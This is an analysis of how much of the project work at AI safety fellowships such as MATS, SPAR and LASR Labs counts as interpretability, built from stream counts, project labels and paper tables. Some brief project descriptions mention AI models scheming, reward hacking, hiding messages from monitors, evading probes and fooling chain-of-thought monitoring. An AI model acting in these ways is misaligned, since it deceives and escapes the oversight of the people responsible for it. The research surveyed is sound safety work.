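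The site still has to be read with care. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* says that control and oversight streams counted mathematical skill strongly against applicants, but the table on the same page shows a small positive weight. The commentary may belong to an earlier version of the analysis. The counts of streams and applicants are more useful here because readers can check some of them against MATS's own pages.

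A classification of 34 empirical streams puts eight in interpretability, 11 in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 13 in control and oversight, two in security, and one in a miscellaneous group. Turner's group, Team Shard, is counted in both interpretability and control, so the total is 35. The classification excludes three streams that had dropped out, and Nanda's because he has a separate selection process. Adding his stream brings interpretability to 9 of 35 streams, or 26 percent.

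That percentage is too high for the whole cohort because it leaves out most governance and theory streams. *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* has a wider list of 46 streams, with the number of applicants each one ranked. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso's, dropped out. The list omits Nanda's stream and the "megastream", a group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations who take fellows together. Removing Garriga-Alonso's stream and adding the other two gives 47.

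Most of these streams are easy to exclude because they work on subjects such as policy, forecasting, security or control. The table shows the ones that might count as interpretability. The megastream rankings come from *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, another page of the selection analysis.

| Stream | Narrow | Broad | Applicants ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Yes | Yes | 5 |
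| Alignment Research Center | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Paul Riechers and Adam Shai | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Arthur Conmy | Doubtful | Yes | 7 |
| Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt | Doubtful | Yes | 2 |
| Neel Nanda | Doubtful | Yes | Not given; about 8 places |
| Team Shard | No | Doubtful | 12 |
| Megastream | No | Doubtful | 6 |

The narrow count is therefore 4 of 47 streams (9 percent), or 7 (15 percent) with the doubtful cases. The broad count is 7 of 47 (15 percent), or 9 (19 percent) with the doubtful cases. The selection analysis includes at least one more interpretability stream than this table, because its group of eight excludes Nanda and probably excludes the megastream. One extra stream would raise the broad share by two percentage points.

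### The hard cases

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, is working on a "theoretically grounded approach to mechanistically explaining neural network behavior", according to MATS. That is close to the narrow definition of interpretability, which doesn't require experiments. ARC wants fellows with a strong background in mathematics, and its work could be mistaken for pure theory, so a count limited to the empirical track might miss it.

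Nanda's stream is harder to classify. He describes his approach to interpretability as pragmatic, which means finding out what stands in the way of a good outcome by the time AI reaches human level, then picking the problems that researchers can study on today's models. Fellows might study a model's internals in depth or use "simpler black box methods like reading and carefully intervening on the chain of thought". Projects of the second kind fall outside both definitions. The stream is in the broad count because its mentor and many of its projects use model internals, but counting all eight fellows would probably be too generous.

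According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy, who has moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, proposed three kinds of project: interpreting reasoning models, getting models to show strange behaviour that nobody had trained into them, and building model organisms. Only the first is interpretability by subject, but MATS describes the stream as evaluating interpretability techniques on safety problems, so it is included in the broad count. A project comparing probes with simply questioning the model would meet the broad definition if probes were the main method, but it would not meet the narrow one.

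MATS lists model internals as one of the megastream's research areas, alongside control, oversight, model organisms, security and the welfare of AI models, and says there are others. Megastream fellows hear dozens of pitches at the start and spend about a week trying out projects before they state their preferences, so readers cannot tell from the mentors or the description how many will do interpretability. Team Shard also left the topic open, offering to support almost any empirical work with a conceptual motivation.

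### From streams to fellows

Streams differ in size, and there is no public list of how many fellows each one took in summer 2026. The number of applicants that a stream ranked gives a rough idea. With the megastream, the streams made 263 rankings in total, not counting Nanda's. Suppose that Nanda took eight of the 120 fellows and that the other 112 places went to streams in proportion to their rankings. The estimated number of interpretability fellows is then

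8 × n + 112 × r / 263,

where r is the number of rankings by the interpretability streams, and n is 1 if Nanda's stream counts and 0 if it does not.

| Definition | Rankings (r) | Nanda counted? | Estimated fellows | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, clear streams only | 24 | No | 10 | 9% |
| Narrow, with doubtful streams | 33 | Yes | 22 | 18% |
| Broad, clear streams only | 33 | Yes | 22 | 18% |
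| Broad, with doubtful streams | 51 | Yes | 30 | 25% |

The upper narrow figure is almost certainly too high. Only two of Nanda and Conmy's ten fellows in summer 2025 worked on a project that might meet the narrow definition. With the same mix in 2026, about two of their 11 or so fellows would qualify, making the narrow share about 10 percent. The broad share could also be a few points below 18 percent if several of Nanda's fellows worked only with text.

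Rankings are also an imperfect guide to how many places each stream filled. Jeff Alstott's stream ranked 25 applicants, far more than any other, and probably took well under a fifth of them, the share a typical stream would take. If only five of those rankings counted, the clear broad estimate would rise by less than one percentage point, because Alstott's list is a small part of the total. The megastream could distort the estimate more, because it ranked only six applicants but has enough mentors to take many more.

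Interpretability's share is small despite high demand from applicants. The eight interpretability streams in the selection analysis drew 604 applicants, or about 76 per stream, compared with 64 per stream for evaluations and 48 for control and oversight. The interpretability streams ranked 6.8 percent of their applicants, the lowest rate of the three. Prospective interpretability mentors had also faced the lowest acceptance rate in winter 2024-25, so the field has had more interested applicants and mentors than places for them.

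Nanda's training phase also supplied trainees to other streams. He again planned to train about 32 people for summer 2026, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an announcement on the mailing list DMANET. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, part of the selection analysis, follows 23 of his trainees who were also in MATS's general application process. Thirteen of them were ranked by at least one stream, although some of those rankings may have been Nanda's own. A trainee who joined a governance or control stream should count under that stream, even if their earlier work was interpretability.

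### Autumn 2026

MATS's eleventh cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December, so it has no completed projects to count yet. MATS's *Autumn 2026* again includes ARC, and MATS also advertised a stream under Sharkey. But the new biosecurity track adds streams on protective equipment, AI tools for biological threats and mathematical modelling of pandemics. If the number of interpretability fellows stays the same while this track adds places, interpretability's share will fall.

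A count of autumn streams could easily include some mentors twice, because MATS's empirical track page lists both the megastream and an "Anthropic Stream" with nearly identical descriptions. The Anthropic mentors seem to have been part of the megastream before they recruited under their own name.

### Has the word itself moved?

Nanda's fellows in 2023 mostly tried to explain specific computations, as in the study of the attention head that suppresses repeated words. In July 2025, MATS still described its interpretability track in similar terms, asking whether researchers could reverse engineer networks from their weights, or find and alter the structures behind goals and dangerous capabilities.

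Nanda had already changed direction by then. He told applicants that summer that he had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse engineering a network. He was more excited about studying a model's high-level properties, which he calls model biology, and about applied interpretability, which means putting the methods to practical use and rigorously testing whether they help. He would still supervise basic science, but held it to a higher standard. He also advised people to try the obvious method first, because it is easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders when something simpler would do. He still called all of this mechanistic interpretability. His description for summer 2026 was broader and explicitly included methods that do not look inside the model.

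Other mentors have kept the older meaning. Sharkey's stream for summer 2026 was about parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts that each do some of the computation. MATS quotes him as saying that, after work on toy networks, the method was ready for language and vision models. In the later description he shares with Bushnaq, the main aim is still to improve methods for reverse engineering, and applicants normally need some mechanistic interpretability experience. The meaning has changed in one large stream and partly in Conmy's, but not across the field.

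Six of the 11 posters in the summer 2025 interpretability track roughly fit MATS's own description of the track. The other five were about secret knowledge, chains of thought, sparse autoencoders for text data, reward model biases and accidental patterns from post-training. They fit Nanda's later description much better, because each uses whatever method is convenient to learn something about a model or its data.

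Applying his description to the whole catalogue adds posters from other tracks. The four candidates already considered for the broad count would qualify, as would "Concept Poisoning", which tries to detect a model's internal states from its outputs, bringing the total to 16 posters. Two more, on whether models can obscure their written reasoning, are borderline.

| What counts as interpretability | Posters out of 71 |
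|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour by internal computations (narrow) | 3 to 6 (4 to 8%) |
| Reading or editing internals to explain or detect (broad) | 7 to 13 (10 to 18%) |
| Any suitable method for understanding a model (Nanda, 2026) | 16 to 18 (23 to 25%) |

Replacing the narrow definition with Nanda's would thus add between 10 and 15 posters to the category. The direction of the change matters more than the exact number, because "any suitable method" doesn't clearly separate interpretability from evaluations, and a more generous reader could add several more.

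The circuit and sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 and 2024 count as interpretability under either description, while many of the later projects count only under the new one. Counting projects by mentors' own use of the word would therefore understate how far research on model internals fell as a share of the program.

The narrow count has the opposite problem as a measure of how many interpretability researchers MATS supports. Nanda had ten fellows in winter 2023-24 and eight in summer 2025, and he planned for about eight in each of the next two cohorts. His stream shrank from 16 percent of fellows to about 7 percent mainly because MATS grew. The narrow count fell more steeply partly because the work those fellows do has also changed.

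## SPAR, counted from its project lists

SPAR still used interpretability labels in 2026, after MATS had dropped its own. They appear on 25 of the 137 projects (18 percent) SPAR offered that spring. Based on project descriptions, the broad share was 12 to 18 percent, down from roughly 28 to 40 percent a year earlier. The number of interpretability projects rose over that year, but SPAR tripled in size and most of the new projects were on other subjects.

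### How SPAR works and how it grew

SPAR began as a student program. In the first round, in spring 2023, 12 researchers supervised 38 participants, according to *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023), by the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). The organisers thought MATS set a very high bar for mentors, and that graduate students and some MATS fellows could supervise undergraduates well. Groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford helped run the fall 2023 round, according to Sett's *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*. Kairos took over from spring 2025, as SPAR (2024) told prospective mentors.

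SPAR's *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI* gives the timetable for spring 2026. Mentors applied by 5 December and heard back on 15 December. Applications for fellows, whom SPAR calls mentees, opened on 17 December, and they had four weeks to choose among the projects. The research ran from 16 February to 16 May. Each round ends with an online demo day.

Mentors pick their own fellows. In fall 2025, projects drew between five and 249 applications each, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to six to ten projects, 33 percent got a place, compared with 13 percent of those who applied to one or two.

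| Round | Projects offered | Projects at demo day | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 11 listed | – | 38 |
| Fall 2023 | 18 in the first of two waves | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | 43 | 165 |
| Fall 2025 | More than 80 | More than 90 | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | – | – |

The demo-day page lists 165 different people (SPAR, 2025). SPAR had expected just over 200 fellows for fall 2025, but Kairos reported 309, in 55 countries.

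### The labels of spring 2026

SPAR gave each project in its spring 2026 list between one and five labels, for a total of 281, or about two per project. The two interpretability labels are mechanistic interpretability and developmental interpretability. The second usually means the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. No project has both labels.

| Label | Projects | Share of the 137 projects | Share of the 281 labels | Share if a project's labels split its credit |
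|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 14% | 7% | 9% |
| Developmental interpretability | 6 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Either | 25 | 18% | 9% | 11% |

Alignment was the most common label, with 32 projects, followed by international governance with 22. The two interpretability labels together would come second.

When it opened the round, SPAR announced 18 mechanistic interpretability projects out of more than 130. The finished list has 19. The announcement did not mention developmental interpretability, so the labelled share based on it is at most 14 percent. The announced categories overlap, since their totals add up to about 166.

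MATS gave each project a single track in summer 2025, and 15 percent were in interpretability. Labeling SPAR's projects the same way would have lowered its share to somewhere between 6 and 18 percent, because only eight of its 25 interpretability projects have no other label.

Some of the labels are hard to explain. Two projects have the developmental label, but neither tries to explain what a model is doing. One is about using quantization (storing a network's numbers less precisely) to make a model's outputs exactly reproducible, so that outsiders can verify what ran. The other investigates why identical inputs can give different results on different machines. Both also have the label "Other", so perhaps none of the specific labels fitted them well.

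### Spring 2026 by method

Each listed project has a description, usually one to three sentences long, which is enough to apply the narrow and broad definitions roughly. The table sorts every project that is labeled interpretability or might deserve that label.

| Decision | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 9 | Sparse geometry; belief geometry; automating circuit interpretability; circuit analysis for monitoring; one-layer networks; temporal crosscoders; attribution methods; feature-resolved attention; interpretable updates |
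| Broad, possibly narrow | 4 | Implicit personalization; structural fingerprinting; SLICE; latent reasoning |
| Broad only | 4 | Representation engineering; temporal activation monitors; detecting poisoned models; adversarial training using model internals |
| Possibly broad | 8 | Hiding thoughts from probes; encoded reasoning; belief-action gap; model organisms for misalignment; data attribution and model diffing; self-awareness; two projects on steering chains of thought |
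| Neither, despite the label | 5 | White-box scheming precursors; self-led agents; localized finetuning; quantization; non-deterministic inference |

The narrow count is therefore 9 to 13 projects (7 to 9 percent), and the broad count is 17 to 25 (12 to 18 percent). The shares for MATS's summer 2025 posters were similar, at 4 to 8 percent and 10 to 18 percent.

"White-box scheming precursors", a project by Mia Hopman of Apollo Research, is labeled mechanistic interpretability but meets neither definition. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues goals of its own. Hopman proposed to measure how likely a model is to produce a scheming response, because this probability might rise before any such response appears in a test. White-box methods use information from inside a model, but the probability of a response is part of the model's output.

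Niels Warncke's project on localized finetuning is a closer call. Different parts of a language model may do different jobs, such as storing facts or copying patterns from the prompt, and he proposed to train only some of these parts, which would change how the model generalises from its training data. The project edits weights, but it does so to control what the model learns, so it falls outside the broad count for the same reason as gradient routing.

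SLICE, by Jaehyuk Lim and Caleb Maresca, also trains a model, but the training is meant to divide an ordinary language model into specialised components that people can interpret. That puts it in the broad count, like the MATS poster on rank-1 adapters. It is doubtful under the narrow definition because the description includes no plan to use the components to explain a behaviour. Its second label, "Economics of AI", seems to be a mistake.

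The broad count includes Uzay Macar's project on latent reasoning, which is labelled as chain of thought but not as interpretability. It concerns models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. There is no written reasoning to read, so a researcher has to work with the model's internals. The broad count also includes Andy Arditi's project, which SPAR labelled only as alignment. Arditi proposed to train one model to search for odd behaviour in another, with a reward based on the second model's activations.

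The two steering projects could be counted as interpretability or not. In one, Iván Arcuschin Moreno proposed steering models to write out more of what influences their reasoning, which would partly reveal what a model is doing and partly control its behavior.

The upper broad count excludes five labelled projects and includes five unlabelled ones, so its total of 25 matches the labelled count, much as in the MATS catalogue.

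### Spring 2023 and spring 2025

SPAR's records of the earlier rounds have titles but no labels or descriptions, so the shares for these rounds are less certain than the ones for 2026.

BASIS listed 11 projects for spring 2023, and three clearly meet the broad definition. Joe Benton's project, on disentangling the representations of features in a network, also meets the narrow one. Nora Belrose and Walter Laurito each supervised work on finding representations of truth inside language models. Laurito's used contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on a model's activations to give opposite outputs for a statement and its negation, without labels for which one is true.

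Two more projects are borderline cases of interpretability. Marius Hobbhahn's fellows played an "auditing game", in which they looked for backdoors hidden in small networks, and Erik Jenner's fellows reviewed the literature on how to describe a computation more abstractly. With those two, the broad count is five of 11. In a list this short, each project changes the share by about nine percentage points.

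The spring 2025 demo day had 43 projects. Six have titles that clearly fit the narrow definition, including "Mech Interp for Robots" and "Understanding Neural Networks with Sparse Autoencoders". The other four concern compact proofs, a hybrid type of sparse autoencoder, superposition, and mechanistic interpretability topics under Curt Tigges. Six more projects meet the broad definition. Two of these, on probing and on mechanistic anomaly detection, meet only the broad one. The remaining four might also meet the narrow one, but their descriptions were not available to check.

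Five titles are doubtful even under the broad definition. "Do LLMs need LayerNorm?" is one of them. Removing LayerNorm, a step that rescales a model's activations, can make the model easier to analyse, but the title doesn't show whether that was the purpose. The project's mentor, Stefan Heimersheim, also supervised the superposition project and another of the five, an attempt to make a toy language model fully sparse. The other three are about the geometry of spatial world models, differences between models after post-training, and the structure of data.

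| Round | What the count is based on | Projects | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Titles listed after the round | 11 | 1 or 2 (9 or 18%) | 3 to 5 (27 to 45%) |
| Spring 2025 | Titles at demo day | 43 | 6 to 13 (14 to 30%) | 12 to 17 (28 to 40%) |
| Spring 2026 | Descriptions of projects offered | 137 | 9 to 13 (7 to 9%) | 17 to 25 (12 to 18%) |

The demo-day page also names everyone on each team, so spring 2025 is the only round where fellows can be counted as well as projects. Of the 165 fellows, 38 (23 percent) worked on projects that clearly meet the broad definition of interpretability. Including the doubtful projects raises the count to 52 (32 percent). Both percentages are lower than the corresponding shares of projects because of two very large teams. One had 24 fellows working on collective intelligence and the other had 17 working on economic risks, while the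 median team had three. Without those two teams, interpretability had 29 percent of both the remaining team places and the remaining projects.

Twelve of the 165 fellows were on more than one team, and Luc Chartier was on three. SPAR allowed this and told fellows it would step in only if their commitments passed 30 hours a week. A total across programs would also count some people twice, such as Yeonwoo Jang, Jorio Cocola and Aashiq Muhamed, who are on SPAR's demo-day page for May 2025 and in MATS's catalogue for that summer.

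### Projects offered and projects run

A project on SPAR's list may never start. SPAR told mentors that they weren't committed to a project until they accepted a fellow, so they could read the applications and then decide not to go ahead. In fall 2025 every project had at least five applicants, so if one didn't start, its mentor probably found nobody suitable or lost interest.

The gap may have been wider in earlier rounds. In spring 2024, SPAR had no application process for mentors and expected to list every proposal it received, according to its *Information on being a mentor*. It now selects mentors before it publishes the projects.

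SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and 43 appeared at demo day, which gives a rough estimate of 93 percent. The true figure may be higher because the poster session was optional, according to SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025). It could also be lower if SPAR added projects after its announcement and some of those were among the 43. The three missing projects hardly affect the interpretability share. If they ran without presenting, the share of clearly broad projects was between 26 percent (if none of them was interpretability) and 33 percent (if all three were).

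The same method doesn't work for fall 2025, because demo day had more projects than SPAR had offered. SPAR announced more than 80 projects in the summer, but *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90. SPAR later described the spring 2026 round as about 50 percent larger than the fall one, which also implies about 90 projects in the fall. SPAR may have added projects late, or some teams may have split their work in two, and either could hide cancellations.

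The number of spring 2026 projects that ran can only be guessed from earlier rounds. If 93 percent ran, or about 128 projects, the share labelled interpretability would be between 12.5 percent, if all nine cancelled projects had the label, and 19.5 percent, if none did.

Governance projects may have been less likely to go ahead. Charles Martinet proposed six, and Aaron Scher and Anemone Franz each proposed four on governance or biosecurity. Mentors typically spend 2 to 10 hours a week on SPAR, according to its *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, so some of these proposals were probably alternatives to one another. If these three mentors ran only two projects each and everyone else ran all of theirs, the labelled share would rise from 18 to 19 percent.

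### Why the share fell

The fall from spring 2025 to spring 2026 is probably real, because the broad ranges for the two are far apart. Matching even the upper figure for 2026 would require counting only eight of the 43 projects in 2025, which would mean excluding every project with an even slightly ambiguous title. Judging the 2026 projects by title alone would not close the gap, because several of them, such as "Structural Fingerprinting", qualify only on their descriptions.

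Much of the change came from SPAR's expansion into other fields. Only about four of the 43 project titles in spring 2025 are on policy, governance or strategy. SPAR offered more than 30 policy projects in fall 2025, and for spring 2026 it invited proposals on anything that might help transformative AI go well, including biosecurity for the first time. In the spring 2026 list, 53 of the 137 projects are labeled as policy, governance, strategy or biosecurity, and none of them is interpretability under either definition.

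Interpretability's share still falls, but by less, if those fields are left out of both rounds. It had 12 to 17 of the other 39 projects in spring 2025 (31 to 44 percent) and 17 to 25 of the other 84 in spring 2026 (20 to 30 percent). If that share had stayed the same, interpretability would have made up 19 to 27 percent of the whole 2026 list instead of 12 to 18. The expansion into policy and biosecurity therefore accounts for a little more than half of the fall. The rest happened within technical research, where SPAR offered many projects on evaluations, security and alignment training.

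The series has no figures for fall 2023, spring 2024, summer 2024 or fall 2025, and SPAR's announcements of these rounds do not give interpretability totals. Sett described the first 18 projects of fall 2023 only as "predominantly in alignment research", which could include a lot of interpretability or very little. The broad shares in spring 2023 and spring 2025 are similar, but the share could have peaked in between, as it did at MATS in winter 2023-24.

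Interpretability probably made up a smaller share of projects in fall 2025 than in spring 2025, since at least a third of the fall projects were on policy, about the same proportion as in spring 2026. In January 2026, Kairos did not expect to hold another round until the fall.

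## LASR Labs and other fellowships that publish their projects

Fellows at LASR Labs wrote ten papers in 2023 and summer 2024. Four or five of them were interpretability in the broad sense, and two or three in the narrow sense. The broad share was higher in 2024 than in 2023, but each cohort had only five papers. The evidence on 2025 is consistent with anything from a small further rise in that share to a steep fall.

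LASR's papers are easier to count than MATS's because every LASR team has to write one. A complete list of LASR papers therefore includes every project, unlike MATS's paper lists.

### The 2023 cohort

LASR Labs was formerly called AI Safety Hub Labs. In summer 2023, AI Safety Hub had 22 fellows in five teams. They worked part-time or full-time for 12 weeks, without pay because funding was short.

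The team under Nandi Schoots wrote the only paper that is clearly interpretability. They studied contrast-consistent search, the probing technique that one of SPAR's first teams also used. A statement and its negation produce different activations in a model, and the team wanted to clarify what the probe finds in these pairs. They devised another training objective for finding a direction along which the midpoints of all the pairs lie close together while the two activations in each pair lie far apart. The resulting probes were similar to those from contrast-consistent search.

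The paper helps explain how a probe extracts information from a model, but not how the model uses that information, so it counts as interpretability only in the broad sense.

It is doubtful whether a second paper counts as interpretability. Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team fine-tuned language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and asked which features of the input the models came to rely on. The models relied more on features that had been easier to extract from them before fine-tuning. Researchers often use probes to measure how easy a feature is to extract, which would be a reason to include the paper in the broad count. But the work was mostly training runs, and the question was how fine-tuning generalises.

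The other three papers meet neither definition. Francis Rhys Ward's team tested whether language models believe the lies they learn to tell. The team inferred the models' beliefs from their behavior, although a probe might have been useful. Lewis Hammond's team defined collusion between learning agents and proposed three ways to reduce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Joar Skalse's team compared 17 ways of specifying a task for reinforcement learning, according to which tasks each can express.

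One or two of the five papers count as interpretability under the broad definition, and none do under the narrow one. Under the broad definition, 4 of the 22 fellows (18 percent) worked on interpretability, or 9 (41 percent) if Cirstea's team is included.

When AI Safety Hub announced the results, workshops had accepted three of the five papers (Schoots's, Cirstea's and Hammond's). Counting only those three would raise interpretability's share to one or two papers out of three.

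LASR may also have run an earlier cohort. In 2024, it listed concept extrapolation (extending a learned concept to new situations) among the subjects of past rounds, but none of the five papers from 2023 is on that subject.

### Summer 2024

LASR Labs lists five papers for summer 2024, three of which are about model internals. "A is for Absorption" examines a fault in sparse autoencoders. A feature may seem to represent something general, such as words that begin with A, but fail to activate on certain words because a more specific feature activates instead. A second paper evaluates artificial activations for GPT-2 built from autoencoder features. Both papers count as narrow under the rule used for MATS's papers from the same summer, which included work on how to find features.

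The third paper is about stable regions in the residual stream, the running set of activations that a language model's layers read from and add to. Inside a stable region, small changes to the activations barely affect the output. The paper clearly belongs in the broad count, but it is a doubtful case for the narrow count because it describes how a model responds to changes in its activations more than it explains any particular behaviour.

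The last two papers study behaviour. One is about language models that collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. The other is about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

The narrow share is therefore 40 or 60 percent, and the broad share is 60 percent. The narrow share would drop to 0 or 20 percent if papers about the autoencoders themselves didn't count.

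The choice of supervisors may explain some of the increase from 2023. In October 2024, LASR said its supervisors had come from Apollo Research, Decode Research and leading British universities. Decode Research builds interpretability tools, and Apollo had an interpretability team at the time. A year later, LASR mentioned Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in place of Apollo and Decode, along with the universities.

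### The cohorts of 2025 and 2026

Two papers can be placed in the spring 2025 cohort, which ran from 10 February to 9 May. Both teams credited "LASR Labs 2025" without naming a season, but they posted their results before the summer cohort began on 28 July.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (Arrrlex, williambankes and colleagues, 2025) used probes to identify high-stakes conversations. It meets the broad definition of interpretability but not the narrow one. *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Arnav, Bernabeu Perez and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard that monitors a model's written reasoning. It meets neither definition.

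The spring cohort probably wrote six papers. LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the cohort's papers, and later mentioned three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. The summer cohort started too late to submit, so those three were probably the spring cohort's accepted half. Because four of the six papers are unclassified, the broad count could be anywhere from one to five, or 17 to 83 percent.

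Riggs and Robertson (2025), in *LASR Labs*, named six supervisors for summer 2025 and described the projects in general terms. Most were on monitoring and control, some using probes and others using only a model's inputs and outputs. The rest included work on evaluation and on guarantees in reinforcement learning. One project, by Mia Hopman and her team, studied the behaviour of agents. Hopman, who later offered the SPAR project on precursors of scheming, describes varying an agent's instructions and tools, the stakes, and the amount of oversight to see when it would scheme.

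If each supervisor had one project, at least four of the six projects were on monitoring and control. At least one of those used probes and at least one did not. Assuming neither of the other two projects used model internals, the broad count is between one and three of six, or 17 to 50 percent.

The supervisors' earlier work suggests the true number was one or two. Joseph Bloom is known for tools that train sparse autoencoders, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had supervised the spring paper on probes. The same method gives three of six for winter 2026, counting Krasheninnikov again and adding Stefan Heimersheim and Kola Ayonrinde, who both work on mechanistic interpretability. LASR also listed mechanistic interpretability among that cohort's topics, along with evaluation awareness, model organisms, training dynamics and the faithfulness of written reasoning.

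These are counts of supervisors, and the MATS catalogue for summer 2025 showed that a mentor's field can be a poor predictor of a fellow's project. The summer 2026 cohort, which runs until 16 October, is even harder to assess because LASR's latest list of nine supervisors combines it with the previous cohort.

The table shows the papers and projects that have enough detail to classify.

| Cohort | Subject | Narrow | Broad |
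|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Deception in language models | No | No |
| 2023 | Collusion between learning agents | No | No |
| 2023 | Contrast-consistent search | No | Yes |
| 2023 | Ways to specify tasks | No | No |
| 2023 | Features learned in fine-tuning | No | Doubtful |
| Summer 2024 | Absorption in sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes |
| Summer 2024 | Synthetic activations | Yes | Yes |
| Summer 2024 | Stable regions | Doubtful | Yes |
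| Summer 2024 | Hidden messages | No | No |
| Summer 2024 | Reward hacking | No | No |
| Spring 2025 | Probes for high-stakes conversations | No | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | Monitoring written reasoning | No | No |
| Summer 2025 | Conditions for scheming | No | No |

Two or three of the 13 projects are narrow (15 or 23 percent) and five or six are broad (38 or 46 percent). The first ten are a better basis for a pooled share because they make up two whole cohorts, whereas the three from 2025 are only the ones whose teams described them separately. Of the first ten, 20 or 30 percent are narrow and 40 or 50 percent are broad.

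### How little five papers can show

In a LASR cohort of five papers, each paper accounts for 20 percentage points of the share. Counting Cirstea's paper as interpretability doubles the broad share for 2023. In the MATS catalogue, reclassifying one of the 71 posters changes the share by only 1.4 points. The share of MATS fellows working on interpretability fell by 21 points between winter 2023-24 and winter 2024-25, which is about as much as reclassifying one paper would change the share in a LASR cohort of five.

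Pooling the cohorts by year helps only a little.

| Year | Papers or projects | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 1 or 2 (20 or 40%) |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 or 3 (40 or 60%) | 3 (60%) |
| 2025 | About 12 | 0 to 7 (0 to 58%) | 2 to 8 (17 to 67%) |

LASR's 2024 papers included more interpretability than its 2023 papers. This doesn't necessarily mean LASR had become more inclined to support interpretability, because two cohorts under the same policy would still differ by a paper or two depending on who was free to supervise.

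Chance could produce a 2024 total of three or more interpretability papers without any change in policy. If four of the ten papers are interpretability and the five that belong to 2024 are chosen at random, this happens in 66 of the 252 possible selections, or 26 percent of the time. If Cirstea's paper also counts, five of the ten are interpretability and the figure is 50 percent.

The narrow count gives slightly better evidence of a rise. The chance that all the narrow papers would be from 2024 is 8 percent if there were three and 22 percent if there were two. But there are three only if the paper on stable regions is included, and both counts depend on including papers about autoencoders.

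Testing whether LASR followed MATS would take many more cohorts. If LASR's underlying share of interpretability papers fell from 44 to 23 percent, as the share of fellows did at MATS, a researcher would need about 75 papers from before the fall and 75 from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is 15 cohorts of five papers each on either side of the fall, and LASR now runs two cohorts a year.

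When the data are pooled, the broad share does not change after 2024, but the kind of interpretability seems to have changed. The 2024 papers were about features and the structure of activations, while the 2025 projects used probes to monitor models. Even this shift is uncertain, because the topics of four spring 2025 papers are unknown and mechanistic interpretability was again among the topics in 2026.

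### ERA and the effect of a governance remit

LASR's projects are all technical, which makes its share look high beside that of a program with a wider remit. The share for a whole program is

share = t × s,

where t is the fraction of its fellows who do technical research and s is the interpretability share among those fellows, provided that nobody outside technical research works on interpretability. Two programs with the same s can report very different shares.

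ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, England, may be an example. One commenter estimated in 2024 that two-thirds of its fellows worked on governance or technical governance. If that is right, at most one-third could have worked on interpretability. If 44 percent of that remaining third did, matching MATS's share for winter 2023-24, interpretability would have been about 15 percent of ERA.

The two-thirds figure is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a single comment. Checking it properly would require a list of ERA's fellows and their projects. That list might also change the split, because technical governance overlaps with technical research. For example, a project on verifying which model a company is running could fall under either.

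GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* describes a three-month program devoted entirely to AI governance research, so its interpretability share is close to zero by design. Including it in an average across fellowships would lower the overall interpretability share without showing what technical fellows worked on.

The remit also matters when comparing LASR with MATS. Excluding MATS's governance and strategy track, 18 of the remaining 69 fellows in winter 2024–25 were in interpretability, or 26 percent instead of 23. The same exclusion raises the broad range for summer 2025 posters from 10–18 percent to 11–21 percent. LASR's 2025 range of 17–67 percent overlaps with MATS's adjusted range, so the two programs may have had similar shares that year, or LASR's may have been several times as high.

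### Who chooses the projects

MATS chose to reduce the share of interpretability in its portfolio for winter 2024-25, which partly explains the decline there. Other programs had no reason to make the same choice at the same time.

LASR's staff select supervisors much as MATS selects mentors, but fellows' preferences also have some influence, since an unpopular project could be dropped if LASR offers more projects than it has teams. The need to finish a paper in the remaining 12 weeks may matter more. This deadline favours questions that a team can answer with experiments on existing models, and much interpretability research is of that kind. A higher share of interpretability projects at LASR than at MATS could therefore reflect the format, even if both programs valued interpretability equally.

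AI Safety Camp leaves more of the choice of topic to its project leads. In 2023, it had 14 teams, each working from an original proposal, and it invited people with research ideas to apply for the next round. Its share of interpretability projects therefore depends on who submits proposals as well as on which ones the organisers accept. If many prospective leads want to do interpretability, that share could rise in a year when MATS was cutting its own.

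AI Safety Camp is a good candidate for a second series of small cohorts because it has published summaries of its teams' work for 2023 and 2025. Someone would first have to classify the projects by method, and with 14 teams, each decision would change interpretability's share by about seven points. They would also have to decide what counts as research. The camp grouped its 2025 projects by topic, and one topic, stopping or pausing AI, included a project to help the campaign group PauseAI grow. If a fifth of a cohort's projects were interpretability and a quarter were campaigns, excluding the campaigns would raise interpretability's share from 20 to 27 percent.

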